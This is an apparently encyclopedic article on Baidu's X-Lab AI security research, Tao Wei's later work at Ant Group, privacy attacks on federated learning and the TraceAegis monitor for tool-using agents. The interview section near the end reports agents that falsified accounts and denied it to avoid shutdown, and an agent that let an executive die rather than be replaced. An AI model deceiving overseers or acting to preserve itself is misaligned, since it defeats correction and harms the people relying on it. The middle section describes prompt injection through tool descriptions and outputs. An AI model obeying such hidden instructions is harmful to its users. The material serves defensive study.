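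They could not retrain the commercial models, so they tried defenses on a small model of their own that distinguished cats from three kinds of fish. Filtering out noise and training on rotated and gray images raised accuracy from 50 to 95 percent against speckled noise, and from 70 to 80 percent against rotation. Against blending, accuracy started at 25 percent, the level of random guessing among four classes, and rose only to 40 percent. These results are weak evidence of how the defenses would work on a service that must choose among thousands of labels.

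None of the four services belonged to Baidu, so the study does not show whether Baidu's own image recognition would have done better. An abstract of the work appeared at a cloud security workshop in 2019, and its additional authors included Hao, Wang and Jia. Goodman, Hao and Wang also spoke about cloud image services at DEF CON China that year, and Goodman wrote a paper on the subject, *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020).

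### AdvBox and Perceptron

AdvBox collected known methods of attack and defense in one package, so that engineers did not have to write their own. Given a model F and an image O that F classifies correctly, the software searches for an altered image A such that F(A) ≠ F(O) and the distance D(A, O) stays below a limit ε. Users can measure the distance by the number of pixels changed, the largest change to any pixel, or the overall difference between the images.

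The AdvBox toolbox worked with models built in Baidu's own PaddlePaddle and in five other systems, including Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. The 2018 version offered eight attacks for users with access to a model's internals and two for users without it, along with five defenses. Baidu said it used AdvBox widely inside the company, but gave no details. The toolbox's main component builds on an earlier one called FoolBox.

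The Beijing team gradually added demonstrations and related tools. Baidu's *Advbox Family* lists software for detecting adversarial examples, a section on data poisoning (tampering with the examples a model learns from), an attack on face recognition and a service for detecting faked faces. At DEF CON China in 2019, the team showed a "Stealth T-shirt" whose printed pattern hid the wearer from an open-source object detector. Goodman and colleagues said that the pattern was smaller than in earlier work and less affected by folds and turns, but supported this with pictures and gave no success rates.

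X-Lab had a separate framework for measuring robustness, Perceptron, which Goodman and colleagues call a sub-project of AdvBox. It tests models against deliberate attacks and ordinary disturbances such as blur, changes in brightness, rotation and bad weather. For each type, it searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so different models can be compared on the same scale. It accepts image classifiers and object detectors built in TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras or PaddlePaddle, and can also test cloud services. According to its documentation, Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, the framework can also provide verifiable bounds on robustness. Such a bound is a stronger result than a failed attack because it shows that no change below a certain size can cause an error.

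Neither tool appears to be maintained. AdvBox's last recorded change was on 15 February 2023, and a 2026 copy of its index entry, Ecosyste.ms' *Advbox Family*, shows no later activity. Ecosyste.ms' *perceptron-benchmark* lists Perceptron's last change as 8 August 2022, but the index last checked that repository in March 2023. AdvBox was far more popular, with about 1,390 GitHub stars to Perceptron's 61. However, an outside catalog entry titled *AdvBox* describes its documentation as incomplete and notes that some of the advertised attacks were hard to find in the code.

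### Security, Safety and Privacy

Baidu divided its work on AI into Security, Safety and Privacy. Judging by the projects, Security dealt with deliberate attacks, Safety with errors under ordinary conditions, and Privacy with the data that models use. In Chinese, the word 安全 can mean either security or safety. AdvBox fits best under Security, while Perceptron's documentation describes it as a test of both "safety and security properties".

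Baidu listed MesaTEE, X-Lab's enclave platform, under Privacy. In a May 2019 talk, *MesaTEE SGX*, Ding (2019) presented the platform as a basis for trustworthy AI and data analysis. This gave X-Lab's systems research a place in the new program, but an enclave does not prevent a model inside it from misclassifying an image.

Neither the scheme nor X-Lab's published work on models covered whether an AI system might pursue goals its developers never intended or deceive its users. The published work dealt mostly with whether classifiers and detectors interpreted images correctly.

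Even the narrower problem of misread images remains unsolved. In 2026, researchers used an infrared flashlight and less than $50 of equipment to fool traffic-sign recognition in physical tests. However, attacks on object detectors still tend to work poorly on models other than the one they target.

Baidu also contributed to Chinese standards work on AI security. It was one of 29 institutions that wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) from TC260, the national committee for information security standards, and Baidu comes first in the appendix of company examples. The individual authors include a Liu Yan and a Wu Yuesheng, probably the AdvBox developers of those names. In December 2020 Baidu contributed to *人工智能安全框架* (2020), an AI security framework led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Baidu's partner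 in the OASES alliance.

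## Tao Wei's move to Ant Group and Baidu Security since 2020

Tao Wei left Baidu for Ant Group, the Hangzhou company behind the payment app Alipay, most likely between August 2019 and November 2020. The HITB GSEC conference still listed him as head of X-Lab in August 2019. The later date comes from a paper he and five co-authors posted in November 2020, which dblp lists as *Privacy Leakage of Real-World Vertical Federated Learning*. The team later revised and retitled the paper and added a seventh author. The revised version, *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2020), lists an Ant Group email address for Wei.

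Tao Wei's affiliation could have been updated during the revision. But four of his five original co-authors are also listed there as Ant employees, so he was probably already at Ant when the first version came out. No announcement of his appointment has been found.

By November 2025, Tao Wei was a vice president of Ant Group, its chief technology security officer, and chairman of its subsidiary Ant Misuan (蚂蚁密算), according to China Daily (2025). Ant Misuan sells technology for working with confidential data.

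### X-Lab without Wei

The X-Lab name was still in use in autumn 2020. For its virtual Asian conference, held from 29 September to 2 October, Black Hat listed Hao Xin, an AdvBox developer, as a staff scientist at Baidu X-Lab and Wang Wenhua as a researcher there. These listings are the latest dated uses of the name found so far.

A third Baidu speaker at the event, Shupeng Gao, appeared under "Baidu Security Lab", according to Black Hat. The two names had referred to the same group in 2017, so the difference does not indicate a split. Tim Xia, an Android security researcher who spoke in May 2022, listed his employer only as Baidu in his Black Hat biography. This is weak evidence that the name had disappeared, since Xia may never have belonged to X-Lab. It is unclear whether Baidu closed the group, merged it into another team or stopped using the name.

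Two of the AdvBox developers may have followed Wei to Ant Group. A 2025 paper on AI agents lists a Yan Liu and a Yang Wang at Ant Group alongside him. A Yan Liu also started AdvBox, and a colleague named Yang Wang maintained it. Both names are common in China, but it would be quite a coincidence for Wei to have worked on the security of AI models with two different pairs of people with the same names.

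The Sunnyvale researchers' later employers are harder to trace. dblp lists a 2021 paper by Wei and Yueqiang Cheng on finding code vulnerable to Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors guess their next instructions, and a 2022 paper by Wei and Yunhan Jia on the robustness of object detectors. Research often appears after its authors have changed jobs, so neither paper shows where Cheng or Jia was working when it was published. The later employers of Yulong Zhang, Yu Ding and Zhenyu Zhong are also unknown.

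### Protecting data while computers use it

At Ant, Wei researched privacy, which had been one part of Baidu's AI program. The 2020 paper was about federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without sharing their raw data. In vertical federated learning, the organizations hold different data about the same people. For example, a bank and an online shop with many customers in common could train a better model of credit risk than either could alone.

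Weng and colleagues attacked two widely used methods. The first, logistic regression, fits a weight to each fact about a customer. In the protocol they studied, a third party called the coordinator issues an encryption key. The bank and the shop encrypt their intermediate results, combine them and send them to the coordinator, which decrypts them and sends back corrections to the model's weights. Those corrections come from multiplying the private data by other numbers, so a participant who colludes with the coordinator can work backward from the products to the data. In the team's tests, this recovered all of the other side's training data.

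The second method, XGBoost, builds a series of decision trees and needs no outside coordinator. Suppose the bank knows which customers defaulted. It sends the shop encrypted numbers for each customer. The shop groups the customers by some feature, such as spending, and returns an encrypted total for each group. A dishonest bank can plant recognizable values among its numbers and use the totals to work out who was in which group. That reveals how customers rank on the feature, though not the exact figures. When the two sides trained a single tree, the attacker recovered this partial ordering with 100 percent accuracy. A classifier trained on the stolen orderings was as accurate as one trained on the original data.

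The tree attack is more worrying because it needs only one dishonest participant. The first attack achieves complete theft only if the coordinator joins in, and a careful company would choose a coordinator it trusted. Weng and colleagues replied that nothing in practice guarantees the coordinator's honesty. They ran the experiments in FATE, an open-source framework from the Chinese bank WeBank, but the weaknesses lie in the protocols and could affect other software that uses them.

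Much of Wei's later work concerns stronger ways to compute on data without exposing it. dblp lists ten journal and conference papers under his name for 2025, several of them on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on data that stays encrypted. Given that output and his executive post, he probably directed more of the research than he carried out. Some of the work applies to language models. *PUMA: Secure Inference of LLaMA-7B in Five Minutes* (2023) describes a way to run one of Meta's models without revealing the data involved. *UnsafeCop* (2024) addresses a gap left by X-Lab's Rust project with a way to check the "unsafe" sections of Rust programs.

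Ant has turned this line of research into a business. On 6 September 2024, its subsidiary Ant Cryptographic Computing Technologies, apparently the English name for Ant Misuan, introduced the SecretFlow Cloud platform. The platform keeps data private from collection to final use, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Ant Group launches secure computing platform at Shanghai conference* (2024). China Daily reported that Ant Misuan won an award at the 2025 World Internet Conference for cryptographic computing based on "trusted environments", a term that usually covers enclaves like those X-Lab had worked on.

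Protecting data this way normally slows the computer down. In *专访蚂蚁集团韦韬* (2026), an interview with the Chinese trade publication Datayuan, Wei said that Ant Misuan's system had completed a standard set of complex queries on one terabyte of data in 1.21 times the time needed without protection. He said federated learning and similar methods require a hundred or a thousand times the resources of ordinary computing. The 1.21 figure comes from database queries, so it does not show how much the protection would slow down a large language model.

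### Checking what an agent does

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which has two authors mentioned earlier, is about agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools such as databases and web services. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description or in the text it returns, and the agent may follow them. Developers usually respond by training the model to resist or by writing rules about what it may do. Liu, Ruan and colleagues objected that rules take a lot of work to write and still miss attacks. They borrowed a method from systems security that records how a program normally behaves and looks for deviations.

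Their system, TraceAegis, uses only the inputs, outputs and order of the agent's tool calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record these, so the system also works when the agent's instructions and reasoning are secret.

The paper's main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It first looks up keywords for the symptoms, then analyzes the patient's description, and then calls a tool for each suitable department. TraceAegis learns the normal pattern and checks new cases against it:

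1. It sorts the tools into levels using past records of normal behavior. The keyword search comes first, the analysis second and the departments third. The agent may call tools on the same level in either order, since a patient with ankle pain and anxiety can go to orthopedics or psychiatry first.
2. It splits the records into short sequences that recur, such as keyword search, analysis, orthopedics.
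3. It summarizes the conditions under which each sequence makes sense. For example, the symptoms should match the department.
4. When a new record arrives, it checks the order of the calls. An agent that chose orthopedics before looking up the symptoms would fail here.
5. If the order is normal, it checks the meaning. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the previous check and fail this one.

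A record counts as normal only if it passes both checks. In the paper's notation, Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P), where P is the sequence of calls.

The team tested TraceAegis on simulated work in health care and corporate purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal records for each. It scored 0.93 in health care and 0.96 in purchasing on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses abnormal cases or raises false alarms. It also caught attacks by the red team of an unnamed technology company, a group employed to attack the company's own systems.

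These are good scores, but nearly a fifth of the test records were abnormal. The share would probably be far smaller in ordinary use, so a detector with the same error rates would raise many more false alarms for every real attack. The system also depends on clean training records. New data can add relationships between tools but never remove old ones, so an attack mistakenly included in the "normal" history could remain an accepted pattern.

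### Wei on losing control of AI

X-Lab's published work on models had not covered the possibility that an AI system might deceive its users, but by 2026 Wei was discussing it publicly. He told Datayuan that people could lose control of AI in three ways, the first of which was losing control of what it does. For example, he described an experiment in which researchers told agents that their company was in financial trouble and that the agents would be shut down if it failed. According to Wei, every leading agent falsified the accounts and denied it when asked. He also described a scenario in which an agent took two seconds to decide to let a chief technology officer die because the officer planned to replace it. Neither study is named in the interview, so it is hard to tell how the researchers set up the tests or how often the agents behaved this way.

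The second kind of failure comes from the systems' limits. An agent repairing a program cannot see the whole program, cannot reliably return to an earlier working state, and may never finish. Each repair also fills part of the model's context window, until the original purpose no longer fits and new fixes create new bugs. The third kind is leaks of confidential data through AI tools.

Wei's remedy comes from software engineering. People now describe an agent's task and limits in ordinary language, which he said agents obey inconsistently. He would have experts write a specification using only sequences of steps, choices and loops, with no jumps between them. Programmers adopted this discipline decades ago to make code easier to follow, and in an agent it prevents the software from skipping checkpoints. Ordinary code would handle fixed procedures, such as how many checks an operating room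 must make, and the model would handle only questions that need judgment. The system would check each of the model's answers before passing it on, to keep mistakes from spreading.

This could stop an agent from sending a payment before someone approves it. It helps less when the model's answer is wrong but plausible, because the outcome then depends on how good the check is. Wei seemed to accept that some errors would get through. He said the cost of absolute security would be unbearable and proposed that companies run old and new systems side by side, collect data on failures and eventually insure against them. He was also promoting a product, an AI system for businesses built on these ideas that Ant Misuan had launched in April 2026.

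### Security and ethics committees at Baidu

By 2020, several bodies at Baidu shared responsibility for security. The chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, chaired the Security Committee, created five years earlier. Baidu also had a security working group, security leads in individual departments, and separate committees for privacy and data. This was an improvement on 2018, when Ranking Digital Rights had found no such disclosure. But an organization chart does not show how often the committees met or whether they could stop an unsafe product.

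Charice reports in *Baidu unveils Apollo 2.5, wins 100th partner BYD* that Baidu announced a dedicated security lab for its driverless cars, the Apollo Automotive Cybersecurity Lab, in April 2018, on the first anniversary of its Apollo driving platform. X-Lab was also studying attacks on driverless cars that year, but it is unclear whether the two labs shared staff.

The evidence found so far does not show who led Baidu Security in these years. Wang chaired the committee, but that does not mean he ran the division. It is also unclear what became of Ma Jie, who headed the division in 2017, and what position Chenfu Bao has held since his work at X-Lab. Information is also missing on the division's products and tests for large language models since 2023, and on any part it has in the Chinese AI industry's safety commitments of December 2024.

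Baidu's company-wide principles for AI are better documented. The investment manager Federated Hermes traces them to Baidu's 2020 environmental, social and governance report, which set out four principles proposed by the chief executive, Robin Li. The highest was that AI should be safe and controllable. The others were that AI should give people more equal access to technology, help them learn and grow instead of replacing them, and bring them more freedom. Baidu set up a technology ethics committee in November 2023 and published more detailed governance principles in August 2024.

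Li Zhenyu, the committee's chairman, had run Baidu's Intelligent Driving Group until Wang Yunpeng replaced him, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu Appoints New Head of Intelligent Driving Unit to Spur Commercialization*. Insiders told Yicai Global that Baidu had made the change to bring its driverless cars to market faster. Li also became an assistant to the chief executive, which gave the committee a direct link to the top of the company.
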